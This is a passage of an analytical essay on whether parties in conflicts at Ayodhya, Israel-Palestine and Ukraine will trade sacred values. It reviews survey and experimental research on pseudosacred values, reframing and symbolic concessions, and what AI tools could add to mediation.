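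In September 2010, the High Court in Allahabad voted two to one to divide ownership of the 2.77-acre site equally among the god Ram, whom Indian law treats as a person able to own property; the Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order; and the Sunni Waqf Board, which manages Muslim endowments. All three appealed. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling in 2011 and remarked that nobody had asked for a partition. Each claimant chose to risk losing everything rather than accept a guaranteed third, as Hassner's account would predict. But claimants who expected to win the whole site might have appealed even if it had been ordinary land.

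In March 2019, the Supreme Court sent the case to three mediators: a retired judge, a Hindu spiritual leader and a lawyer experienced in mediation. They met the parties in private but had failed by August. Most of the Hindu litigants had opposed mediation from the start. The bargaining range may have been very narrow, since a lawsuit destroys far less than a war. If the legal costs and the risk of riots came to only 2% of what the site was worth to the parties, a party slightly too confident of winning would have seen no reason to settle.

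In October, on the last day of the court's hearings, Indian newspapers reported that the Sunni Waqf Board had offered to give up the site in return for, among other things, protection for other mosques. Other Muslim litigants said they had not agreed to this. The reported condition fits Toft's theory. A 1991 law fixes the religious character of India's other places of worship as it was in 1947, but Hindu nationalists had long said they also wanted the sites of mosques in Varanasi and Mathura. A better mediator could have widened the talks to include those sites, since a settlement that ended all such claims might have been worth more to Muslims than any plot of land. But the Hindu litigants in the Ayodhya case could not have bound every other Hindu who might go to court.

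On 9 November 2019, five Supreme Court judges unanimously awarded the whole site for a temple. They held that the demolition of the mosque had been illegal and ordered the government to give the Waqf Board five acres elsewhere. They rejected the partition, partly because they thought it would not bring lasting peace.

This is close to the binding arbitration that Powell compares to his lottery. The parties faced uncertain odds, one side got everything, and the state could enforce the result. There was no major violence after the judgment, but the government had deployed thousands of police, and Muslims make up only about a seventh of India's population. A leading Muslim organisation rejected the five acres, saying that nobody may exchange the land of a mosque, but the Waqf Board accepted them. The temple opened in January 2024, and Hindu litigants have continued to press their claims in Varanasi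 and Mathura. In December 2024, the Supreme Court barred lower courts from accepting new suits of this kind while it considered whether the 1991 law was valid.

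## Whether people who call a value sacred will still trade it

The Sunni Waqf Board may have traded away something it held sacred when it accepted five acres at Ayodhya, or it may never have considered the mosque's land sacred. Psychologists disagree about how often people who call a value sacred would refuse to trade it.

### The pseudosacred argument

Tetlock's experiments in 2000 showed that people condemn anyone who puts a price on a life. Thinking about such a trade also made participants keener to act in support of the value, which Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing. But Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, point out that most of this research involved low stakes. Because no community can pay an unlimited amount for every cause it calls sacred, it has to weigh those causes against money as the stakes rise, usually without admitting it.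 For example, a health service that describes life as priceless still declines to buy some drugs because of their cost.

On one view, many values are only pseudosacred: people defend them when doing so requires little sacrifice, but give way when the sacrifice grows or when someone describes the trade in acceptable terms. For instance, people who object to a market in human organs may tolerate one if told it is the only way to save certain patients. If this view is right, a mediator would need only a large enough offer and an acceptable way to describe it.

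Atran and Ginges reply with their field experiments, in which offers of money made absolutists angrier. A defender of Tetlock could answer that the sums were small, since the billion dollars a year that the settlers considered came to roughly $140 per Israeli. But Ginges and colleagues also tested a much larger benefit, in one experiment with settlers and one with refugees, where the improved deal promised their people a life of peace and prosperity, free of violence from the other side. Absolutists reacted to this as they did to money. A mediator could hardly offer more, although the researchers measured anger and expected violence, not how anyone would vote.

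The two camps disagree less than it seems, because Ginges and colleagues accept that people trade one sacred value for another. Tetlock's argument about limited budgets is also strongest for a community with many sacred causes, since a movement devoted to one city can sacrifice a great deal for it before running out of things to give up.

### Challenging a refusal

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) tested how firm protected values are. In the first experiment, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as buying clothes from a firm that uses child labour. The students ruled out 57% of them, however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine benefits that would justify the actions they had ruled out. They could do so for about half of these actions but changed their answers for only about 10%.

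In a later experiment, the same request had more effect. Refusals fell from 48% to 34% for the actions that participants had to reconsider, and hardly changed for the others. Most of the exceptions they thought of traded like for like, such as letting some people die to save more. Another group imagined being an American president who had to cut one of two programmes they had called untouchable. In 66% of cases, they did not think cutting one was immoral, and in 23%, they said that such choices can always be avoided. People were also less absolute when the harm was small or unlikely.

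Many people who refuse to trade a sacred value may never have weighed it against anything else, so their refusal may be neither a bluff nor a firm conviction. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* explains that a sacred value spares its holder that weighing, much as someone who never drinks doesn't have to decide when they have had enough. A mediator who asks for exceptions may be prompting people to do it for the first time. Asking is more likely to work with a student thinking about lead pipes than with a refugee who has thought about returning home all her life.

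Other evidence suggests that stated refusals predict what people do. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which participants chose between pairs of opposing statements, on topics from belief in God to a preference for Macs over PCs, and said whether any sum would make them switch. Their answers strongly predicted whether they would sell their position for real money in an auction, though the sums were far smaller than a peace deal might offer.

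When Sheikh and colleagues asked 334 Americans the same question, the respondents refused to switch at any price on an average of 22 of the 31 statements. A mediator who set aside everything a party said was not for sale might have little left to negotiate.

*Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values* (Ruttan and Nordgren, 2021) reports seven studies in which people who saw others use a sacred value for gain then regarded it as less sacred. They were less willing to donate to related causes and less resistant to trading the value. Such use seems to change people's sense of what is normal without provoking the outrage that an open sale would. So a leader who repeatedly invokes a holy city to win small concessions may weaken his own followers' attachment to it. If he is bluffing when he calls the city non-negotiable, the other side may gradually find the bluff easier to expose.

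### Ranking whole peace deals

Negotiators have to accept or refuse a whole package, and people may react differently to a package than to a question about one value. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank packages between March and May 2022. Interviewers met the Palestinians in person in the West Bank and Gaza, while the Israelis answered online.

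Each package had eight components, and each component either kept the status quo or changed it as the table describes. That makes 2⁸ = 256 possible packages, too many to rank, so each participant ranked eight, starting with four cards and adding the rest one at a time. They then placed a ninth card representing the status quo.

| Possible change from the status quo | In the best joint package? |
|---|---|
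| Israel stops building settlements, evacuates those deep inside the West Bank and keeps those beside the 1967 line | No |
| Palestinians recognise Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people | Yes |
| An independent Palestinian state, with equal land swaps and no Israeli troops | No |
| People, vehicles and goods move freely between Israel, the West Bank and Gaza | Yes |
| Anyone may visit the holy sites and worship freely | Yes |
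| Each side has its capital in its own part of Jerusalem, with the Old City undivided | No |
| Both sides release an agreed number of prisoners | Yes |
| Palestinians receive 40% of the water instead of 29% | No |

From the rankings, the researchers estimated how much each side gained or lost, on average, from each change. The value of a package to one side is then

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈,

where β is the estimated gain or loss from a change, and x is 1 if the package includes that change and 0 if it does not. The status quo is worth zero, so a package lies in the bargaining range if V is positive for both sides. This was true of 55 of the 256. All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the Jewish nation-state, which was the change Israelis valued most. Palestinians most valued an end to settlement building.

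The best joint package is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. It would make daily life easier for Israelis and Palestinians but leave out the main territorial questions. Settlement building would continue, there would be no independent Palestinian state, and Israel would keep its capital in the whole of Jerusalem. Both sides even preferred a package of recognition, free movement and access to holy sites over one that combined recognition with a Palestinian state and a fairer division of water.

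One reason may be that the best package would not require Palestinians to renounce their claims to a state or Jerusalem, so someone who holds those claims sacred could accept it. The package might be a useful starting point for a mediator. But Erekat's objection to leaving Jerusalem until last could also be raised against it, because it would give Israel the recognition it values most and postpone the Palestinians' main demand.

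The survey also left out two of the hardest issues, the right of return and sovereignty over the platform in Jerusalem. The 55 packages therefore show only that the two publics could agree on many other issues.

### What the averages hide

Cavatorta and colleagues assume that respondents would accept a loss on any component in return for large enough gains on the others. Someone who regards recognition of Israel as a betrayal would rank every package that includes it below every package without it. But someone who merely disliked recognition very much might rank the nine cards in the same order, because no card offered a large enough gain to tell the two apart. The estimate treats both as having a strong preference that something could outweigh.

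Averaging can also make a package count as acceptable when most people would rather keep the status quo. If 40% of a population values a package at 3 and the other 60% values it at −1, the average is positive (0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6). If some of the 60% are absolutists, no improvement elsewhere in the package will win them over. Even a few absolutists can do great damage. In 1995, one Israeli who opposed giving up land assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin.

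A quarter of Israelis ranked the status quo card first, above all eight packages they saw. This group was younger, more male and more Jewish than the sample as a whole. Another 17% ranked it last, and more than half of those were Arab citizens. Among Palestinians, 41% ranked it last and only about 5% ranked it first. Some of the Israelis who preferred the status quo might have accepted a package they were not shown, but a mediator could not assume so.

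Israelis who had suffered an attack, or knew someone who had, were much less willing to compromise than other Israelis. Cavatorta and colleagues found a bargaining range of 23 packages for this group (29 in their conclusion), compared with 99 for other Israelis. The group was about six times as averse to a settlement freeze and twice as averse to sharing the capital. Its members were also more likely to live in Jerusalem or in settlements, but the difference remained when the researchers allowed for that. Gaza had seen far more deaths than the West Bank, yet its range was similar, at 56 packages against 53. The survey came before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, so today's range may well be smaller.

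The 55 packages are still evidence for Tetlock's view. In 2011, Sheikh and colleagues surveyed Palestinians aged about 12 to 18, and about 87% said that Palestinians should not even think about recognising the right of the Jewish people to Israel, no matter how great the benefits. Eleven years later, every package that Palestinians on average preferred to the status quo, and that Israelis would also accept, included a similar recognition. Gazans even valued it positively. Adults may be more flexible than teenagers, and opinion may have changed. But people can also treat a direct question as a chance to declare their loyalty, whereas they rank packages by what they would choose. A mediator who only asked the direct question might never have proposed any of the 55.

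### Ukraine

The experiments by Dill and colleagues are better suited to detecting an absolute refusal, because they varied how much harm holding out would cause. Each Ukrainian participant chose four times between two strategies that could differ in both the harm they would cause and the settlement they would lead to. If people weigh harms against benefits, a higher death toll should make them accept a worse settlement. If they follow a rule, the death toll should matter mainly when both strategies lead to the same settlement.

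Ukrainians mostly chose as if following a rule, both in 2022 and in the repeat study that ended in January 2025. When the settlements differed, no cost changed people's choices by as much as six percentage points. Answers hardly changed in the repeat study when Dill and colleagues showed half the participants much higher costs, with up to 160,000 soldiers killed and a 45% risk of a nuclear strike over a year. This counts against Tetlock's prediction that deference falls as stakes rise, although the stakes were hypothetical.

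The real toll of the war may have had more effect. In the repeat study, 76% to 77% of participants rejected a Russian-controlled government whenever it was an option, compared with 79% in 2022. But when it was not an option, the share who chose to keep all of Ukraine's territory whatever the toll fell from 72% to 65%.

People who absolutely refuse to give up land may not consider it sacred. They may instead expect Russia to take the land and attack again, which is Powell's commitment problem. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) tested this between 21 November and 2 December 2026. *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (Grushetskyi, 2026) reports that interviewers read each of 1,026 people one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In each version, Ukraine would hand over the rest of the Donbas, its eastern industrial region, in return for Western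 security guarantees.

| What the interviewer said about the guarantees | Absolutely unacceptable | Ready to accept |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 61% | 33% |
| Ukraine withdraws first, and the American guarantee excludes troops, closing the skies and free weapons | 75% | 19% |
| Western troops deploy first and must repel any new attack | 51% | 42% |

Opposition was 24 percentage points lower with the strongest guarantee than with the weakest, so many people who called the deal absolutely unacceptable were objecting partly to the guarantee. A guarantor could win some of them over. The 51% who refused even the strongest version may hold the land sacred, or they may doubt that Western soldiers would fight. About 340 people heard each version, so the ten-point gap between the first and third is near the limit of what chance could produce.

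Support for a concession also depends on its legal form. In a KIIS poll of 1,001 people in late 2025, 39% would accept freezing the front line, but only 25% would accept formally recognising some territories as Russian (Ukrainska Pravda, *Most Ukrainians reject territorial concessions, 39% back freezing the front line*, 2026). Russia would control the occupied land in either case, but a freeze would let Ukrainians keep their claim to it.

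In January 2026, 52% of Ukrainians rejected outright the idea of ceding the Donbas in exchange for security guarantees, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians against giving up territories for security guarantees* (2026). By October, 61% did. Mukhina (2026), in *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas*, notes that Washington had meanwhile eased sanctions on Russia and cut the intelligence it shared with Ukraine. This pressure may have made people more defiant, but it also gave them a good reason to trust an American guarantee less. The share willing to endure the war for as long as necessary fell from 62% in October to 55% by early December, mainly because more people were unsure. Opposition to ceding the Donbas did not fall with it, so people can tire of a war without becoming more willing to give up territory to end it.

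These figures may overstate how firm people are. Russia Matters carries a warning that a patriotic atmosphere encourages Ukrainians to give socially approved answers. Dill and colleagues reduced this problem by having participants enter their choices on a tablet without the interviewer's involvement. But national figures can understate opposition among the people best able to wreck a deal. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2026) reports that many frontline soldiers oppose territorial concessions and strongly support fighting on.

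Violence has not had a consistent effect on Ukrainians' willingness to settle. In surveys from the spring of 2022, reported in *Russia's attacks on civilians strengthen Ukrainian resistance*, people who had experienced attacks were, if anything, more motivated to fight. Dill and colleagues found that the people most affected by the war were more open to concessions than others, though no more sensitive to its future costs. A mediator therefore cannot predict from a community's losses whether it has become more or less willing to settle.

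### How a preference becomes sacred

Gandhi made salt sacred in his campaign against British rule in India. Sheikh and colleagues proposed that people turn ordinary preferences into sacred values by bringing them into religious rituals, and that they do this more when they feel their group is in danger.

Among the 334 Americans who had refused to switch their statements, those who prayed and attended services more often held more values sacred, including values unrelated to religion, but the correlation was only 0.10. The researchers then gave 56 people in New York a list of 20 issues, such as gun ownership and the death penalty. Those who had first answered questions about their religious practice treated an average of 15.9 issues as sacred, compared with 13.5 for the rest. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test.

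In the most relevant study, researchers followed 600 young Palestinians. Between 2006 and 2008, they recorded how often participants prayed and attended a mosque, and how much danger participants thought Palestinians faced. In 2011, those who had scored high on both were especially likely to treat East Jerusalem and the right of return as beyond compromise. The pattern did not hold for recognising Israel, perhaps because nearly everyone already refused it. The study cannot show that ritual and fear caused the refusals to compromise, since families that pray often may differ in other ways.

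If the theory is right, a dispute can become harder to settle as talks continue, because new threats make more of its issues sacred. A mediator would do better to raise an issue before it becomes part of sermons and memorial days. Sheikh and colleagues say that values can also lose their sacredness, but that nobody yet knows how. Ruttan and Nordgren's results suggest one way, though a mediator who deliberately degraded a party's values would be unlikely to keep its trust.

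### Telling a bargaining posture from a real refusal

Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often claim falsely that a value is absolute. Ginges and colleagues found that extra money softened people with strong preferences but angered absolutists, which suggests a test. But a mediator who offers a leader money risks insulting one who is sincere, and a bluffing leader can pretend to be angry. It is safer to put different versions of a deal to random samples of the public, as KIIS did. An AI mediator could test many more versions and look separately at the people who refuse all of them. This would show whether the public treats the value as absolute, as its leader claims, though the leader may care about it more or less than the public does.

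Past sacrifices are harder to fake than anger. In June 2006, Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli Air Force general, told Ginges's team that Hamas's refusal to recognise Israel was clearly a core value, because its government would not otherwise put up with an international boycott and let its own officials go unpaid. A bluffer might also accept some losses in the hope of better terms, but would have less reason to keep accepting them once better terms were on offer.

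What a party asks for in return is another clue to whether its refusal is real. Later that month, Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologised for 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. A party holding out for a better offer usually asks for something material. The way people refuse may also help. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, found that a sacred value can make a choice easier even when the choice is upsetting, so a quick, distressed refusal is more likely to be real than a slow, calculating one. This is weak evidence when a diplomat has rehearsed the refusal.

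Since no test is certain, a mediator has to decide which mistake would be worse. Suppose a settlement would be worth G, offering money to a party with a sacred value would do damage L, and the chance that the refusal is real is q. If the offer would succeed whenever the refusal was a posture, the mediator should make it only if

(1 − q)G > qL, which means q < G/(G + L).

If offering money to an absolutist would do three times as much damage as the gain from offering it to anyone else, the offer is worth making only when the chance that the person is an absolutist is below 25%. In Ginges's experiments, 46% of the settlers were absolutists, so a mediator who knew nothing else about a settler should not offer money. If the damage only equalled the gain, the limit would be 50% and the offer would be worth making.

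Treating a real refusal as a bargaining tactic can also produce a settlement that does not last. Dill and colleagues warn that if outsiders force terms on Ukraine that most of its people reject, Ukrainians may find a way to keep fighting, and the peace plan would only briefly pause the war.

If a mediator stops discussing anything that a party calls sacred, it will miss settlements that people would have accepted. It also gives every party a reason to call its most valuable holdings sacred, just as weak players in Hörner's model have a reason to claim to be strong. If an AI followed this rule in thousands of disputes, its users would learn to bluff. The AI could limit each side to one protected issue, which would force a bluffer to choose. But the limit would also penalize honest people with more than one sacred value, such as the Palestinian students who were absolutists about both Jerusalem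 and the right of return.

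## Whether reframing and symbolic concessions work, and what a machine can add

When parties will not trade away a sacred value, a mediator can still try to change what they think it requires. In *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008), Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod argue that this is often possible, because people who would never give up a value still disagree about how to apply it. For example, many American conservatives and liberals draw opposite conclusions about the death penalty from the same commandment against killing. Atran and Axelrod recommend seven methods for reframing, based on historical cases and their interviews with Israeli and Palestinian leaders.

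### Seven methods

The method that requires the least sacrifice is to show respect, ideally through something that matters a great deal to the other side and little to one's own. In 1971, an American table tennis team visited China and lost repeatedly. Table tennis was a matter of national prestige in China but a casual pastime in the United States, so the Americans gave up almost nothing by losing. President Nixon went to Beijing the next year. But both governments also feared the Soviet Union, and they might have found another way to start talking.

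A gesture of respect toward one side can also conflict with a core value of the other in ways that an outsider does not notice. Many Muslims would welcome it if France allowed headscarves in state schools, and most Americans would see little harm in it. But many French people believe that religious signs in school violate the equality of citizens, one of their own core values. An AI mediator trained mostly on American text might suggest allowing headscarves as an easy gesture.

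A second method is to apologise. In 1951, Israel badly needed money but refused to discuss compensation with West Germany until the Germans publicly expressed contrition. After the two sides had negotiated the wording, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told the German parliament that his people were aware of the immeasurable suffering of the Jews, and that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. Atran and Axelrod call this statement half-hearted, but it was enough to begin talks, and in 1952 West Germany agreed to pay Israel three billion marks. Many Israelis still saw the payment as blood money, and protesters stoned the Israeli parliament over it.

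Other apologies have made things worse. Japan apologised repeatedly for its wartime atrocities, but China practically froze relations after Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi visited a shrine that honours convicted war criminals among the dead. In 2000, the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, seemed to apologise to Iran for past offences, but complained that unelected people still controlled its army and courts. A former Iranian diplomat told Atran and Axelrod that Iran's leaders took this as a call for a coup. Atran and Axelrod advise governments to apologise only for what they sincerely regret, and to test the wording in private first.

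A side can also drop outdated claims it has attached to a value. Hamas's 1988 covenant cited *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery by the Russian tsar's police about a Jewish conspiracy. Hamas leaders admitted in private that the *Protocols* might not be factual. Atran and Axelrod suggested that Hamas renounce the forgery, and that Israel distance itself from the old slogan that Palestine was a land without people. John Alderdice, a leading mediator in Northern Ireland, said a similar change there took nine years of back and forth. In 2017, Hamas published a statement of principles that did not cite the forgery and said its fight was with Zionism, not with Jews. It still did not recognise Israel, and the Israeli government dismissed the document as a deception.

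Ambiguity helps when two sides need to describe the same act differently. In 1945, the United States had promised its public Japan's unconditional surrender, while Japan insisted on keeping its Emperor. The American reply in August said the Emperor would be subject to the Allied commander, which implied there would still be an Emperor. Washington could still call the surrender unconditional. By then, Japan had also suffered two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion of Manchuria, so the wording was not the only reason it surrendered.

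Shifting the context means changing which value, or which time, is relevant. Stalin did this in the 1920s when he postponed the worldwide victory of communism indefinitely and gave priority to building it in one country. Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin, offered Israel a ten-year *hudna*, a truce with a religious precedent, in return for a Palestinian state and a full withdrawal from the land Israel captured in 1967. He sometimes said it could be renewed for up to a hundred years. Ami Ayalon, a former head of Israel's internal security agency, told Atran and Axelrod that a *hudna* could allow dialogue if it barred military preparations and did not rule out recognising Israel later. Many Israelis expected Hamas to use the truce to rearm, another case of Powell's commitment problem.

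Leaders can also rank their values provisionally. Early in the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln put saving the Union ahead of ending slavery. David Ben-Gurion accepted a partition of Palestine that left Jerusalem out of the Jewish state, because he wanted a state first. Lincoln went back to the value he had postponed, issuing the Emancipation Proclamation in 1863, whereas Ben-Gurion later argued against settling the West Bank and Gaza. An opponent therefore cannot tell whether a leader will revive a postponed claim.

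Ghazi Hamad, the Hamas spokesman, described a ranking of this kind. He said Hamas might keep calling for an end to Israel while a government it led acknowledged Israel, if Palestinians voted for that in a referendum. He compared this to the difference between the Republican Party's platform and American policy.

The last method is to change who is held responsible. In early 2008, Israel blamed both Hamas and its rival Fatah for rockets fired from Gaza, although only Hamas controlled the territory. If Israel had blamed Hamas alone, it could have protected its understandings with Fatah, which kept attacks from the West Bank relatively low. But it would have given up whatever influence Fatah had over Hamas. Atran and Axelrod say the better choice depended on how much influence Fatah had. An AI mediator with access to good intelligence could help estimate that influence.

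### Symbolic concessions in practice

These cases show that reframing can accompany a breakthrough, but not how often it fails, because Atran and Axelrod chose them to illustrate their methods. Their interviews suggest why leaders might value a gesture. Ariel Merari, formerly Israel's chief hostage negotiator, said that most Israelis stopped seeing rule over the West Bank as a matter of survival once the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) recognised Israel. If he was right, recognition made a sacred value negotiable. But this was one man's impression, and Israel has kept building settlements there.

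An American official told Atran and Axelrod that Ariel Sharon, the Israeli prime minister who removed the settlers from Gaza, had criticised them for wasting money and endangering soldiers. Sharon realised too late, the official said, that he should have called them Zionist heroes making another sacrifice. Saying so would have required little of him, but the 2007 experiments tested only gestures from the enemy, so they don't show whether this gesture from the settlers' own prime minister would have worked.

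Symbolic and material concessions can also work together. At the Taba talks in January 2001, Palestinian negotiators demanded that Israel accept moral and legal responsibility for the displacement of refugees in 1948. They played the demand down after Israel offered to express some responsibility for the refugees' suffering and let a limited number of them return, but the talks ended without an agreement.

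A symbolic gesture can be withdrawn, just as a promise to share territory can. In 2007, Israel's education ministry approved a textbook for Arab third-graders that described the events of 1948 as a catastrophe for many Palestinians. Atran and Axelrod called this a relatively small step because Jewish children would not read the book. Two years later, a new minister had the Arabic word for the catastrophe removed. Adenauer's apology lasted partly because years of payments followed it. A mediator arranging an apology should also ask what the next government could undo and what it would lose by doing so.

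### How mediators handle conflicts over values

*Between a rock and a hard place* (Illes, 2021) reports interviews with 19 Dutch mediators about conflicts over values, mostly between neighbours, colleagues or divorced parents. The mediators listed 66 techniques they used or thought might help, and often disagreed about them. Illes first published the study with Naomi Ellemers and Fieke Harinck in 2014.

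The mediators warned against ordinary bargaining, which failed because people would not give up part of a value. They also warned against exploring the values in depth, which might lead people to defend them more firmly. One mediator thought that doing so would have prevented a settlement. An AI mediator might be prone to exploring values too deeply, since it can talk with each party about its deepest beliefs for as long as the party likes. Several mediators also avoided techniques that intensify emotions, such as encouraging people to vent their anger, although these can break a deadlock in other disputes.

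In 12 of the cases the mediators described, the parties agreed on new rules of behaviour without changing their values. For instance, a Dutch family was angry about late-night noise from its Russian neighbours, who often had relatives to stay. The Russians agreed to warn the Dutch family before visitors came, and the Dutch family agreed to say when the noise bothered them. The Russians could still put family first, and the Dutch family got the courtesy it wanted. Six other cases ended in a compromise and one in failure.

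The mediators chose which cases to describe, so they probably favored their successes. Illes also notes that real disputes mix values with money. A few mediators had threatened to end the talks or pointed to the cost of going to court, which should offend people with sacred values, yet they reported good results. Illes suggests that the threat may have given the parties an excuse to settle, because they could tell themselves they had no choice. Or the parties may only have been using the language of values to argue about resources.

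### Changing how people see their conflict

Peace campaigners often tell people about a conflict elsewhere that ended. Shulman, Reifen-Tagar and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes*, tested how this affects attitudes in four experiments with Jewish Israelis. Some participants watched a three-minute film about the Northern Ireland conflict and the Good Friday Agreement, while others watched a film about tourism there. Neither film mentioned Israel. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the average score after the tourism film, then after the peace film, on a scale from 1 to 7.

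| Date | Participants | Belief that conflicts can change | Support for compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2021 | 178, mostly students | 4.45 / 5.05 | 2.89 / 3.46 |
| February 2022 | 440 | 4.38 / 4.86 | 4.48 / 4.41 |
| May 2022 | 473 | 4.41 / 4.77 | 4.14 / 4.58 |
| August 2024 | 408 | 4.29 / 4.85 | 4.02 / 4.22 |

The peace film made people more likely to believe that conflicts can change in all four experiments. It increased support for compromise in the first and third, but the differences in the other two could easily be due to chance. It did not make people more hopeful than the tourism film did in any experiment. Beliefs often changed less among right-wing participants, whose support a settlement would probably need.

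In the last two experiments, participants rated how much the film had made them reconsider their beliefs about their own conflict. Those who saw the peace film scored about a point higher than those who saw the tourism film, but a tourism film gives people little to reconsider, and the higher scores were still below 3 out of 7.

Shulman and colleagues also tried stating the lesson openly. In May 2022, a third group first read an invented article in which a rabbi drew lessons from Northern Ireland for Israel. In 2024, a third group read that analysts often compare the two conflicts. Neither group supported compromise significantly more than the people who saw the tourism film. Shulman and colleagues suggest that an open comparison may make people defensive, and that they may learn more by making the connection themselves. A mediator who tells a party that its conflict is like another may therefore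 fail to persuade it.

Another approach is to describe the harm the conflict does. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* (Rosler, Hameiri and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 255 Jewish Israelis read about the conflict's current harm to mental health, the economy or democracy, or about an unrelated subject. The texts had almost no effect. In a second experiment with 255 people, the texts warned that Israel would eventually lose either its democracy or its Jewish identity if the conflict continued.

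After the warning about democracy, religious participants were less open to other views of the conflict than a control group, averaging 2.92 against 3.51 on a six-point scale. Secular participants were more open after that warning than after the one about Jewish identity, but they did not differ significantly from the control group after either. The experiment was too small to measure differences between religious and secular people reliably.

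These results are discouraging for the idea that an AI mediator could win people over with better calculations of what a war costs. Giving different people different arguments might work better, but only if each group already cared about the arguments it was given. Neither team asked whether participants held a particular value sacred, and both measured attitudes immediately afterwards. A three-minute film or a short text is also a weak test of what months of mediation might do.

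### Searching for words that both sides accept

Language models have helped Israelis and Palestinians find common wording during a war. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with more than 100 peace activists between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first met separately online. They wrote statements anonymously and voted on each other's. Israeli Jews went first because they belonged to the more powerful side.

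One method for choosing statements scored each by its support in the group that liked it least, so a statement with 95% support among Israelis and 40% among Palestinians would score 40. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series combined the best statements into clearer ones, and native speakers checked them. The participants then voted on the resulting statements, with no AI involved in the count.

The final joint round had about 120 participants and produced ten statements, each supported by at least 84% of every group. Five were demands to world leaders, and the participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. But all the participants already worked for peace, and Konya works for the company whose software the project used. The five demands also avoided Jerusalem, borders and the right of return, so nobody had to give up a sacred claim to support them.

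The most useful reframing came from a conversation between people. The Israeli Jews had said they would not accept anyone justifying the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers reviewed this limit, some worried that it would also stop people from explaining why the attack had happened. They agreed that a justification claims the attack was right, whereas an explanation only describes its causes. Participants could then begin a difficult point by saying they were explaining something, not justifying it. A language model could have suggested the same distinction, but people on both sides would still have had to accept and use it.

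*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models can do more of this work alone. The researchers built 1,661 short conversations in which people from different countries clash over a cultural value. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore argue about what makes a good neighbour. A language model wrote both sides of the conversations, and the researchers chose the turn at which the conflict began. They then asked six models when a mediator should step in.

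The models were right between 11% and 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for choosing at random, and five of the six usually stepped in too early. They seemed to pick an early turn regardless of the conversation's content, and asking them to reason first made five of them worse.

Lee and colleagues then told the models when to speak and tested what they said, using a six-stage scale of attitudes to cultural difference, from denying that it exists to feeling at home in several cultures. A score of 1 means the person the mediator addressed was, on average, one stage further along for the rest of the conversation. The models scored between 0.68 and 1.44, or between 0.74 and 1.54 when they received a guide to the stages. The best models came close to the 1.64 average of the mediator messages the researchers had prepared for the same conversations.

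These results probably understate what AI can do now, because the six models date from 2024 or early 2025. Three of the smaller models scored between 92% and 98% on timing after training on the other conversations, though they may have learned to detect how the researchers' scripts introduced a conflict.

A deeper problem is that the scale counts a mediation as successful if someone comes to see the other culture's view as equally valid. A devout person who believes that God's law binds everyone would have to give up part of that belief to score well. Lee and colleagues warn against using the scale to suppress legitimate disagreement, and admit that a speaker who seems to accept another culture may only be saving face. The Dutch and Russian neighbours settled their dispute without either family deciding that the other's values were as good as its own.

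### What only a party can do

An AI mediator could help with most of Atran and Axelrod's methods by searching for wording, finding gestures that are easy to make, and testing drafts privately with each side, but it cannot make the concession itself. The settlers in the 2007 experiments responded to a deal in which Palestinians gave up something sacred to Palestinians. An AI mediator that recognised the settlers' attachment to the land would give up nothing, so the settlers would have no more reason than before to trust or forgive their enemy.

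However, a mediator can make it safer for each side to go first. Suppose a side loses 2 points by making a statement of regret and gains 3 by receiving one. If both sides make statements, each gains 1. But a side gains 3 if it stays silent while the other speaks, and loses 2 if it speaks alone, so both may stay silent. Now suppose each side gives its text to the mediator, which publishes both texts together or neither. A side that submits a text then loses nothing if the other refuses, and gains 1 if the other agrees. A human mediator can do this too, but a simple program could do it under rules that both sides had checked.

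This only works if the texts stay secret until then, because a leaked apology could ruin a leader at home. It also cannot ensure that either side will act consistently with its text afterwards. If a sincere apology is worth 3 because the other side chose to make it, an apology made as half of a trade may be worth less.

An apology may also lose value if a machine wrote it. Szanton et al. (2025) list research linking apologies to restored trust, forgiveness and a greater willingness to reconcile. In three studies of a workplace conflict, reported in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023), people thought an apology less genuine and were less willing to forgive if the sender had used AI tools to communicate it. Admitting this did not help, but using only one of the three available tools did no harm.

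*How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* describes an experiment with 464 people in which companies' apologies during a crisis seemed less sincere if readers thought an AI had written them.

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies with 3,935 British participants. People judged someone who used AI for personal messages especially harshly, partly because it suggested that the sender cared less. The University of Kent's summary of the research lists apologies among the worst cases. According to the University of Guelph, the judgment was harsh even if the sender used AI only for ideas and feedback and said so.

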